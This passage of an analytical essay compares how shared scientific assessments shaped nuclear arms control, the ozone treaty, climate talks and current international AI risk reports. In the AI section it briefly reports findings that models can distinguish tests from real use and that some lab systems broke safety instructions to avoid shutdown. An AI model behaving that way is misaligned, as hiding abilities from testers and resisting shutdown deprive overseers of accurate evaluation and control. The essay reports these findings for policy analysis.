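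The limits in the agreements depended partly on what satellites could see. Satellites could spot missile silos, which are large and take a long time to build, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile. The 1972 agreements did not limit warheads, and both countries went on to put several on each missile. States could reach an agreement without shared information, but they could limit only what each could check for itself.

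### Did experts or interests produce arms control?

The 1972 agreements are also the main evidence for Adler's (1992) influential claim, in *The emergence of cooperation*, that an American epistemic community of strategists and scientists created the shared understanding behind nuclear arms control. Many of these experts worked at RAND or sat on presidential advisory committees. Leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, so they depended on the experts' theories about how one might start. The experts argued that each side was safer if both could retaliate after an attack, and that a defence against missiles would threaten that balance and encourage the other side to build more missiles.

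In Adler's account, the American government adopted these ideas as the basis for negotiations, they spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty put them into practice. The experts started out as an American community rather than an international one, and even at home they belonged to several factions that had enough in common to oppose the same rivals. If Adler is right, experts in rival countries can begin with separate ideas, provided that ideas can travel between them. One channel was the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides discussed nuclear dangers. At one conference, three Americans and three Soviets proposed monitoring nuclear tests with sealed automatic stations, and both governments then negotiated over the idea.

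Adler presented this explanation as an alternative to structural realism, the theory that states act mainly according to the distribution of power among them. A realist would answer that by 1972 each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. A race to build defences would have cost both a great deal and protected neither, so they had good reason to limit it regardless of what their strategists wrote. Steve Weber, whom Adler discusses, offered a related explanation, in which nuclear weapons made the two superpowers joint custodians, a role that set them apart from other states.

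The timing of the Soviet shift on missile defences is consistent with both persuasion and self-interest. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected President Johnson's argument that missile defences were dangerous, and five years later the Soviet government signed a treaty limiting them. Soviet officials may have come to accept the argument. But the United States had begun building its own defences in the meantime, which gave the Soviet government a self-interested reason to accept a limit.

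Each account also explains something the other does not. Mutual vulnerability gave both countries a reason to restrain the arms race, and the experts' theory explains why they did so by limiting defences, even though defences can seem more humane than missiles. The theory was still well known when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, but the Soviet Union no longer existed and Washington worried more about smaller powers. The experts had influenced the form of the agreement, but its survival depended on whether both governments still found it useful.

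### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. Through on-site inspections and regular data exchanges, the treaty had given the two countries more shared information than the negotiators of 1972 had. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and most of that sharing stopped. Experienced inspectors and years of common data did not save the treaty. In this case a political conflict cut off the information, whereas the worry is that divided information will prevent agreement.

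President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that when he raised the idea in September 2026, Xi Jinping pointed out that the American and Russian arsenals were larger. The United States has about 5,000 warheads and China about 600. Xi can accept these figures and still refuse a limit that might leave China permanently behind, as a realist would expect.

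### The alleged Chinese test

On 6 February 2026, a day after New START expired, the American official Thomas DiNanno alleged at a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling, the method that had outraged Soviet negotiators in 1959. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the 1996 treaty, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for new American tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries.

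The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which runs the monitoring network, made more cautious statements as the dispute developed. In October 2025 its head, Robert Floyd, said the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO, 2025). On the day of the accusation, the CTBTO (2026) said the network could detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and had found nothing consistent with a test at the time in question.

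On 17 February the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion. Floyd responded the same day, in a further CTBTO (2026) statement, that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, which were too weak to determine their cause with confidence from that data alone. Floyd's two February statements are compatible, because detecting a signal is different from identifying an explosion. But the promise of October 2025 was too strong, because small tests could escape identification.

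The signal had a magnitude of only 2.75. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) notes that ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, so even the weakest was more than 100 times as strong. With the Semipalatinsk values in the earlier formula, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of roughly 5 tons. Decoupling could hide a larger explosion. Liang cites a 2012 review that found it had reduced the apparent yield by a factor of up to 70 in salt and could reduce it by a factor of 20 to 40 in other rock. Five tons could therefore represent a real yield of about 100 to 400 tons. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from much larger explosions at a different site, and it does not show that the event was an explosion.

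Independent experts could not settle the question either. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but that one weak signal from one station was not conclusive. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes a search of the network's data for signals resembling those of past events in the region. The search found 30 small events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Their timing suggested that most came from mining and other industry, and Kitov did not single out any as a nuclear test. His comparison events all dated from 2003 or later, after China's last acknowledged test in 1996, so the search did not check for a close match to any acknowledged Chinese test.

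In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one group of tunnels from before and after the alleged test. They saw no significant changes but warned that a test could have left no visible signs or taken place elsewhere. They also considered the area suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock.

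This disagreement looks different from the one in 1959 because outside experts did not divide along national lines. Analysts in Washington, Norway and Vienna all judged the public evidence inconclusive. Data from the shared network also made it very unlikely that a large secret test had taken place on that date, which narrowed what the two governments could argue about. But the data did not resolve their disagreement, and the American government may have evidence that it has not released.

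Inspectors might have learned more by visiting the site, but the treaty's inspection rules are not yet in force. Even if they were, the two sides might disagree about what counts as a test. Liang says the treaty's negotiators all understood it to ban any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, while Rodgers and Bermudez argue that the treaty has no agreed definition of a test.

On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability* (2026). CNN reported that the 16-ton blast in Nevada was the second in a series designed to imitate the alleged Chinese test. If the United States uses the results to support its accusation, China could object to data from American explosions and instruments, much as the Soviet Union did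 after Hardtack II.

Joint measurements would be harder to dismiss. Kommersant's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes confidential talks in 2026 at which American officials proposed new radiation sensors and seismic instruments to check for nuclear tests. CNN reports that the American and Chinese governments have also informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and that American officials would be open to including test sites. One of its sources said the Chinese had first raised the idea, though some former American officials suspected that Beijing only wanted to create a good atmosphere before a summit.

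## What do the ozone and climate negotiations show?

The seismologists of 1959 split along national lines once their figures determined how many foreign inspectors would visit Soviet soil. Atmospheric scientists have agreed much more closely across borders, and governments drew on their work in negotiations over the ozone layer and the climate. The ozone talks succeeded, while the climate talks have mostly fallen short. The two cases help show whether countries need a shared risk assessment to act together, and whether having one is enough.

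### Haas's theory of epistemic communities

Peter Haas made the best-known argument that experts can bring states together. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, listed four things that members of an epistemic community share:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem and how different policies would affect it
- standards for judging evidence
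- a practical project, such as reducing a kind of pollution

Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from a policy debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group that wants the same policy, such as an industry lobby, would keep arguing for it.

In Haas's account, the experts gain influence in three stages. First, a problem is so technical that officials are uncertain what their country's interests are, though they may not notice this until a crisis prompts them to ask for help. The experts then interpret the problem by explaining its causes and ruling out some options, which may change officials' view of what their country needs. Finally, experts take up posts in ministries and international bodies, which keeps their ideas in use after the crisis.

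The theory predicts that governments will act more alike where such experts have access to them, and that politics will decide the outcome where the experts are split. Haas added that experts influence the form policies take, but how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on who has power. The closing article of the same issue, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), likewise makes cooperation depend on whether states put their power behind the experts' ideas. This condition is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on power.

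### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that companies once used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring.

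By September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs, most scientists accepted the basic chemistry and agreed that CFCs were accumulating in the air and would stay there for decades. They disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose and what was causing the Antarctic hole. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023) acknowledges that the proof was not conclusive and describes the treaty as a precaution. According to Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, the "smoking gun" that tied CFCs to the hole came in March 1988, six months after the signing. Governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty.

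The treaty's design let governments with different estimates of the eventual damage agree on a first step and decide on the next one when they had more evidence. Industrial countries at first promised only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and regular scientific reviews would inform any further cuts.

In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) points out that governments acted swiftly on ozone even though the science developed late, but have not got warming under control despite many decades of research on carbon dioxide and the climate. Grundmann therefore disputes the common lessons from the ozone case that science drives policy and that scientists must speak to governments with one voice. The dates partly support this, since governments did not wait for proof. But they shared a theory of the danger, and without it nobody would have thought of restricting a chemical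 that seemed harmless.

Companies' interests also favoured a treaty. A few chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers preferred international limits to purely American ones, which would have handicapped them against foreign competitors. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that ozone depletion was easier to solve with technology than most environmental problems, which gave companies a central role. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* adds that progress on alternatives had begun to make policy easier long before the treaty.

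The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs as the Montreal Protocol required would cost the United States about $21 billion over the long term. It put the benefits at more than $1 trillion, even if no other country took part. The United States therefore had little reason to wait for others to act.

Other countries had less to gain, and the treaty gave them separate reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to sign would lose suppliers and customers, and more of them as membership grew. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from an international fund to help them stop using CFCs. China and India joined after governments agreed on the fund. A country could respond to these incentives without becoming more worried about ozone.

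Haas's study of the case, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, credits an international community of atmospheric scientists and policymakers with gathering the evidence, passing it to governments and CFC makers, and helping them write policies. This is compatible with the explanation that countries acted in their own interests. Most of the benefits in the American estimate came from preventing skin cancer deaths, and counting those benefits requires accepting the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The experts helped the US government work out what its interests were, much as Haas's theory describes. The trade rules and the fund better explain why almost every other country followed.

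The public mattered less than officials and the affected companies. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* cites an American poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which ozone depletion ranked 14th among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol a few months later. A divided or indifferent public did not prevent agreement when both groups were willing.

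### How governments approve climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has inspired proposals for a similar panel on AI, comes closer than any other body to producing a shared risk assessment. It has had up to 195 member governments. Every five to seven years, hundreds of experts review the published research and write reports that can run to thousands of pages. Government delegates meet with the authors to go through each report's summary for policymakers line by line, and they decide by consensus. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, but a government can also block an accurate sentence. Once the delegates approve a summary, all the governments recognise its findings as a factual basis, according to news.at's *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*.

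This consensus can keep material out of a summary. In April 2014, governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on ways to limit climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the report's chapter on international cooperation, wrote afterwards that they would accept the section on that subject only if it left out any text that made even one government uncomfortable. Almost three quarters of the section had to be deleted. Some governments also insisted on removing charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which might have suggested who should do more in the coming Paris negotiations. The deleted material remained in the full report.

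The governments deleted material relevant to how to share out the work but left the summary's account of the danger intact. Something similar happened when delegates discussed outlines for the next reports in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. According to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, complained that some delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "fossil fuels" and "Paris Agreement".

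Governments disagree over when the IPCC should publish its three main reports. The people leading the writing proposed finishing all three by September 2028, in time for a UN review of progress that November. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia and several other countries want the second and third reports in 2029. In October 2026 delegates failed for the sixth time in a row to settle the timetable (Asianet Newsable, *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions*, 2026). On 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the timetable again (Down To Earth, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026).

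The countries that want more time have a respectable argument. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026) quotes Kenya's representative as saying that a very fast process would shut people out, because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time or to take leave for unpaid IPCC work. India's representative also objects, partly on grounds of fairness, that the IPCC's models of future emissions neglect rich countries' past emissions and poor countries' need to develop.

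But critics suspect that oil producers are delaying the reports to avoid pressure to cut emissions. If they are right, the dispute is evidence that shared science matters, because a government would have no reason to delay reports it expected to have no effect on the negotiations. It would also be a case of conflicting interests obstructing shared information, as happened with New START.

### Doubt and withdrawal in the United States

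American climate politics is the best evidence that divided information can damage an agreement. There was little division at first. According to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, championed the UN climate convention of 1992, and the Senate ratified it unanimously. The convention set up the negotiations but did not require any country to cut emissions by a fixed amount.

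Industry was already organising against such obligations. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies helped form the Global Climate Coalition, which publicly questioned the science. Its own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. These documents show that companies promoted doubt on purpose, but not how many votes it changed.

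The Senate had turned against binding limits before the public divided along party lines. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones over the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, exempted developing countries from binding limits, and President Clinton never submitted it for ratification. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 they differed by more than 30 percentage points. Partisan disagreement about the facts therefore cannot explain the 1997 vote, although industry advertising may have influenced it.

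President George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. His main reasons were economic harm and the exemption for countries such as China and India, but he also cited incomplete scientific knowledge. Because countries set their own targets under the Paris Agreement of 2015, President Obama could join without asking the Senate, and later presidents could reverse his decision. President Trump announced a withdrawal in 2017, President Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. In Putnam's terms, only the Democrats' win-set included the agreement.

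Trump has since gone further. In a memorandum on 7 January 2026, he ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention, as JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) reported. The United States had been the IPCC's biggest funder. It will be the first country to leave the convention, on 27 February 2027, according to OKDIARIO's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. Obama and Biden had relied on the convention to justify joining Paris without a Senate vote, so a future president may find it harder to rejoin. Democrats still want to rejoin, and some travelled to the UN summit in Turkey in November 2026 to press for it, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reported.

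The official reasons for leaving combine interests with distrust. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) cites national interests, security, prosperity and sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio added that actors with agendas contrary to America's had captured some of the organisations. Trump has repeatedly called climate change a "scam". It is hard to tell whether the interests or the distrust came first. A president who wants to protect oil and coal has a motive to dismiss the science, but he would also see no benefit in limiting those fuels if he already disbelieved it.

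### What researchers know about climate disinformation

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent scientific organisation, published a review of 300 studies on climate misinformation in June 2025. IPIE (2025) suggested in its press release that misinformation aimed at public trust and political will may be the greatest barrier to climate action. Mongabay India's *Climate misinformation leads people to lose hope and faith in science* (2025) reported that the review also linked misinformation to weaker policy coordination.

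The studies provide good evidence of what the campaigns do. Fossil fuel companies and allied politicians and think tanks now spend less effort denying that the climate is changing and more arguing that the proposed solutions are ineffective, expensive or unfair. Automated accounts spread these messages further. The campaigns often target political leaders, civil servants and regulators, which is relevant to treaties because officials negotiate them.

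The claim that misinformation is the greatest barrier is much less secure. To support it, researchers would have to compare misinformation with other obstacles, such as the cost of replacing coal plants, and estimate how policy would have differed without it. The press release contains no such comparison. According to the release, the research also provides little evidence about Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and platforms withhold the data needed to track how misinformation spreads. The reviewers chose the best-known studies, which may also be the ones with the most striking results. And if companies mislead people to protect their profits, part of the effect that the review attributes to misinformation is also an effect of conflicting interests.

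Some governments have accepted the larger claim anyway. At the COP30 climate summit in Brazil in November 2025, 13 countries signed the Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change's *Declaration on Information Integrity on Climate Change*. It states that disinformation delays urgent action and threatens the global response, but cites no evidence. The signatories promised to support independent media, public access to climate data and international cooperation against false information, but set no targets or deadlines. Brazil contributed $1 million to a related fund, which had received 447 proposals from almost 100 countries, according to UNRIC's *COP30*. The four countries with the highest emissions, China, the United States, India and Russia, did not sign.

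### Accepting the science and disputing the bill

Governments that accept climate science still struggle to agree, which suggests that misinformation is not the main obstacle. At COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments failed to adopt an overall political agreement for the first time since Copenhagen in 2009. The final draft acknowledged that the world would probably exceed 1.5°C of warming, the limit governments had agreed to aim for in Paris. It left out fossil fuels, and the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, as Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reported.

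Accounts of why COP31 ended without a final pact differ, but both describe a dispute over obligations. Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia had opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. According to Vasilopoulos, in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels*, the Saudi negotiator argued that Arab countries had produced less than 2% of historical emissions and that rich industrial countries should bear the main responsibility. A country can accept every IPCC finding and still make that argument. Turkish presidency sources cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* said instead that the Saudis eventually accepted a reference to fossil fuels, and that the Europeans then objected to provisions on trade.

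Countries at the summit were also divided over money. They pledged about $50 million to a fund that helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, against a target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The European governments that declined to give more are among the most vocal supporters of climate science. Similarly, in the threshold experiments, groups with equally precise information failed more often when safety cost them more.

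*Heterogeneity and global climate action* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2025) models how such differences could undermine cooperation. In each period, a country decides whether to act to cut emissions. Its decision depends on how high emissions are, how many other countries are acting (which the paper calls peer pressure), and its own circumstances. In the model, countries keep up a high level of action only if peer pressure is strong and their circumstances are fairly similar.

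A simplified example with five countries, not taken from the paper, shows why. Suppose a country acts if the urgency of the problem, plus one point for each other country that acts, at least equals its reluctance. The five countries have reluctance scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. When urgency is 3, each country has 3 + 4 = 7 points, so all of them act. Emissions then start to fall, and urgency drops to 2. The most reluctant country now has only 6 points and stops. The next then has only 5 points, short of the 6 it needs, so it stops too, and the other three follow in turn. If all five had the average score of 5, they would all have kept acting.

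Here the size of the differences between countries matters, whereas in the race model it mattered only which side of a threshold each state was on. The arithmetic would be the same if some countries were reluctant because they doubted the danger. Galanis and colleagues measured countries' circumstances by factors such as income, vulnerability to climate damage, fossil fuel revenue and political institutions, and measured action by the number of climate laws. The model fits the record since 1989 and projects that countries will miss net zero, the point at which they add no more greenhouse gas to the air than they remove. Unequal interests alone could therefore plausibly produce the shortfall. This does not rule out a role for information, because the factors listed in the paper do not include what people in each country hear or believe.

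### How much of the shortfall could divided information explain?

Nobody has measured this, but the American withdrawals allow a rough estimate. Climate Action Tracker, a research group, calculates that the US exit from the Paris Agreement will add 0.1°C to global warming, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). The group expects current policies worldwide to lead to 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century, which is 1.1°C above the agreement's more ambitious goal of 1.5°C and 0.6°C above 2°C. If divided information were entirely responsible for the American exit, it would account for about 9% of the gap to 1.5°C and 17% of the gap to 2°C.

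These figures could be too high or too low. American leaders also objected to the cost and to China's lighter obligations, so divided information may be only half responsible, which would reduce the lower figure to about 5%. But other countries may have done less because the United States left. If that added another 0.1°C and divided information were again fully responsible, the higher figure would double to about 33%. A plausible range is therefore about 5% to 33% of the shortfall.

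The estimate leaves out disinformation in other countries and the effects of earlier delays. The United States has produced nearly a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide emissions since 1850, so a decade of American hesitation in the 1990s or 2000s could have mattered more than the latest withdrawal. The true share could be above a third if organised doubt caused most of that hesitation, but the unanimous Senate vote of 1997 is a reason to think it did not.

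## How much of a shared assessment of AI risk exists now?

Governments have approved a common scientific text on the climate, and they argue mainly about who should pay. They have not approved one on AI. Experts from many countries wrote three joint assessments in 2026, but none went through the kind of government approval the IPCC uses.

### Three joint assessments

The oldest of the three is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) was published in February and written by more than 30 people under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists read early drafts. Companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a full draft. The writers decided which comments to accept.

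The report said that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in real cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. The report said that progress through 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. That range is honest, but almost any government could find support in it for its existing policy.

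The UN General Assembly created a second body in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. That body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published a preliminary report in July. Its members serve as individuals, and they describe the report as a "broad consensus" that does not commit each of them to every point. The report covers harms as well as benefits, such as AI's uses in farming, schools and clinics. The panel's most serious finding is that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, which may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The members say there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and they note that some systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

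The third document is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The Consensus lists the safety research they consider most urgent, such as tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. It argues that rivals can share much of this research without losing much competitive advantage. But people can agree on what to study without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, so the document is weaker evidence of a shared view of the risk than its name suggests.

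The three documents overlap a good deal in both content and contributors, so they don't amount to three independent confirmations. Bengio helped to lead all three. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the US-based researcher Stephen Casper worked on both the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the safety report. In Haas's terms, the group looks like a young epistemic community, though a sceptic could call it a small circle that keeps endorsing its own conclusions.

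### What Washington and Beijing did

| | Safety report (February) | UN panel's report (July) | Singapore Consensus (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments did | Nominated advisers | Appointed the panel by a vote | Singapore convened it, and several state institutes contributed |
| China's government | Among the listed nominators | Voted for the panel | A research academy under its industry ministry contributed |
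| US government | Not among the listed nominators | Voted against the panel | Not among the listed contributors |

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China and Russia, as AP (2026) reported.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed and that the United States, as the world leader in AI, would do all it could to speed up innovation. She also objected that the UN had chosen the members of its AI panel in a "non-transparent way" and that authoritarian governments might influence such bodies. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), the American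 delegation added that these technologies would determine economic and strategic competition in this century.

None of these objections disputes a scientific finding, and the panel had not yet published any. Most concern power and economic advantage, which favours the view that interests matter more than information. But the worry about authoritarian influence is distrust of a source, and fragmentation includes growing differences in which sources governments trust. Ukraine had a similar objection. It supported the panel but abstained because it believed one member, a Russian expert, had close links to Russian state institutions.

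China voted for the panel and then asked it to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, data and skills) as a core issue. In Geneva that July, its ambassador, Jia Guide, repeated the point. He also said that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, according to EIN Presswire's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). That principle suits China, which wants to sell its AI abroad. China therefore supports the shared assessment, but it most wants the panel to assess capacity-building, a subject on which China has little to lose.

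American companies took part in the safety report, although their government did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among its 18 industry reviewers. No Chinese company was a reviewer, but the Chinese government took part in the report, as did academics from both countries.

### The Geneva dialogue

The UN panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended. The main written result was a non-binding summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of emerging convergence. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise as long as countries weigh its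 risks, and that gaps in infrastructure and skills determine who benefits, though few governments would object to either.

The preparations revealed more disagreement than the summary did. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, whereas most other groups put safety first. These rankings don't measure how dangerous each group thinks AI is. A government with no large data centres might consider AI very dangerous and still think its most urgent need is people who understand it.

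A White House adviser represented the United States at the UN session in Geneva and spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. At a later private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants thought the session had given poorer countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, while others found the session abstract. The UN has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

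Both powers were also gathering supporters elsewhere. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. EIN Presswire's *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from the Chinese conference held at the same time, refers to questions about ethics, data security and regulation. Its language is milder than the UN panel's warning of catastrophe, though governments usually write more mildly than scientists.

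### Approval or independence

In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, which drew on a July 2024 workshop held by Oxford University and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue that governments accept findings more readily when their own officials help settle the text. But negotiating a text takes years, and officials may water down whatever is uncertain or inconvenient. Independent scientists can publish every year and discuss possible futures more freely, but governments then have less reason to treat the findings as their own.

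Pouget and colleagues proposed two assessments of AI because no single process could produce both. The UN would run a broad, slow assessment that governments approved, much like the IPCC's. Academics outside the UN would write a narrower report on the most advanced systems at least once a year. Pouget and colleagues considered three hosts for this report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), and the International Science Council. They thought none was perfect. The safety institutes and the OECD would both have struggled to include China as an equal.

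They also advised against copying the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. That committee works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economics. The UN nevertheless set up a similar panel for AI. The General Assembly appoints the panel, but nobody at the UN has to approve its findings. The safety report still relies on a British government institute and a Canadian research institute for its staff. There are therefore two independent assessments, but none that governments have approved.

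Pouget and colleagues feared that a scientist-led UN body would dilute the discussion of risk and still lack the legitimacy that government involvement brings. The first fear looks exaggerated so far. The July report covers many topics but does warn of catastrophe, and the panel's next publication was entirely about loss of control. The panel also worked fast. Its members took office on 12 February and published the report on 1 July, using figures through May.

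The second fear is harder to assess. Government approval might have given officials in Nairobi or Jakarta a stake in the text. It probably would not have persuaded the United States, which objected to the UN's role. The US has also ordered its withdrawal from the IPCC, even though governments approve the summaries there.

The panel was independent, but its members also had to negotiate its findings. In the United Nations' transcript of the launch briefing, co-chair Maria Ressa said that the most contested findings had required the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) also reported that findings needed broad scientific consensus to be included. Ressa inferred that members are more concerned than the text suggests. She may be right about the members, but the same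 rule would also have excluded disputed claims about AI's benefits, so it does not show that the risks are greater than the report suggests.

### The evidence dilemma

Both the UN panel and the safety report describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI changes faster than evidence accumulates. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but by the time governments have proof, the harm may already have happened.

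The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length becomes 3.3 to 8 times as great in a year, so a year-old measurement is too low by that factor. Over the five years of a fast IPCC cycle, the factor would be at least 380, and an assessment on that timetable would describe systems that nobody used any more.

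Diplomats dealing with ozone faced a milder form of the dilemma. They signed a treaty before they had proof and tightened it afterwards. That worked partly because CFCs build up over decades, which left time to revise the treaty more than once. Governments could try the same with AI by adopting modest rules and reviewing them often, but they might have months between reviews instead of years.

Because of this dilemma, governments can also read the same evidence and disagree about whether to act or wait, depending on whether they fear catastrophe or bad regulation more. More research would help most if it showed where the danger begins. In the threshold experiments, groups that knew where the danger threshold was cooperated far better than groups that did not. That threshold is still unknown for AI, and the Singapore Consensus lists defining clear, usable red lines for loss of control among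 the remaining research tasks.

### Why AI is harder to assess than the climate

Any country can measure carbon dioxide in the air, and climate scientists publish most of what they know. But much of the best information about advanced AI, including test results, usage figures and records of harm, belongs to companies. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first version of the safety report relied only on published sources and had no way to use confidential data. They also warned that competition and legal worries could influence what companies chose to share. They suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect company data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest.

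According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, and most states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

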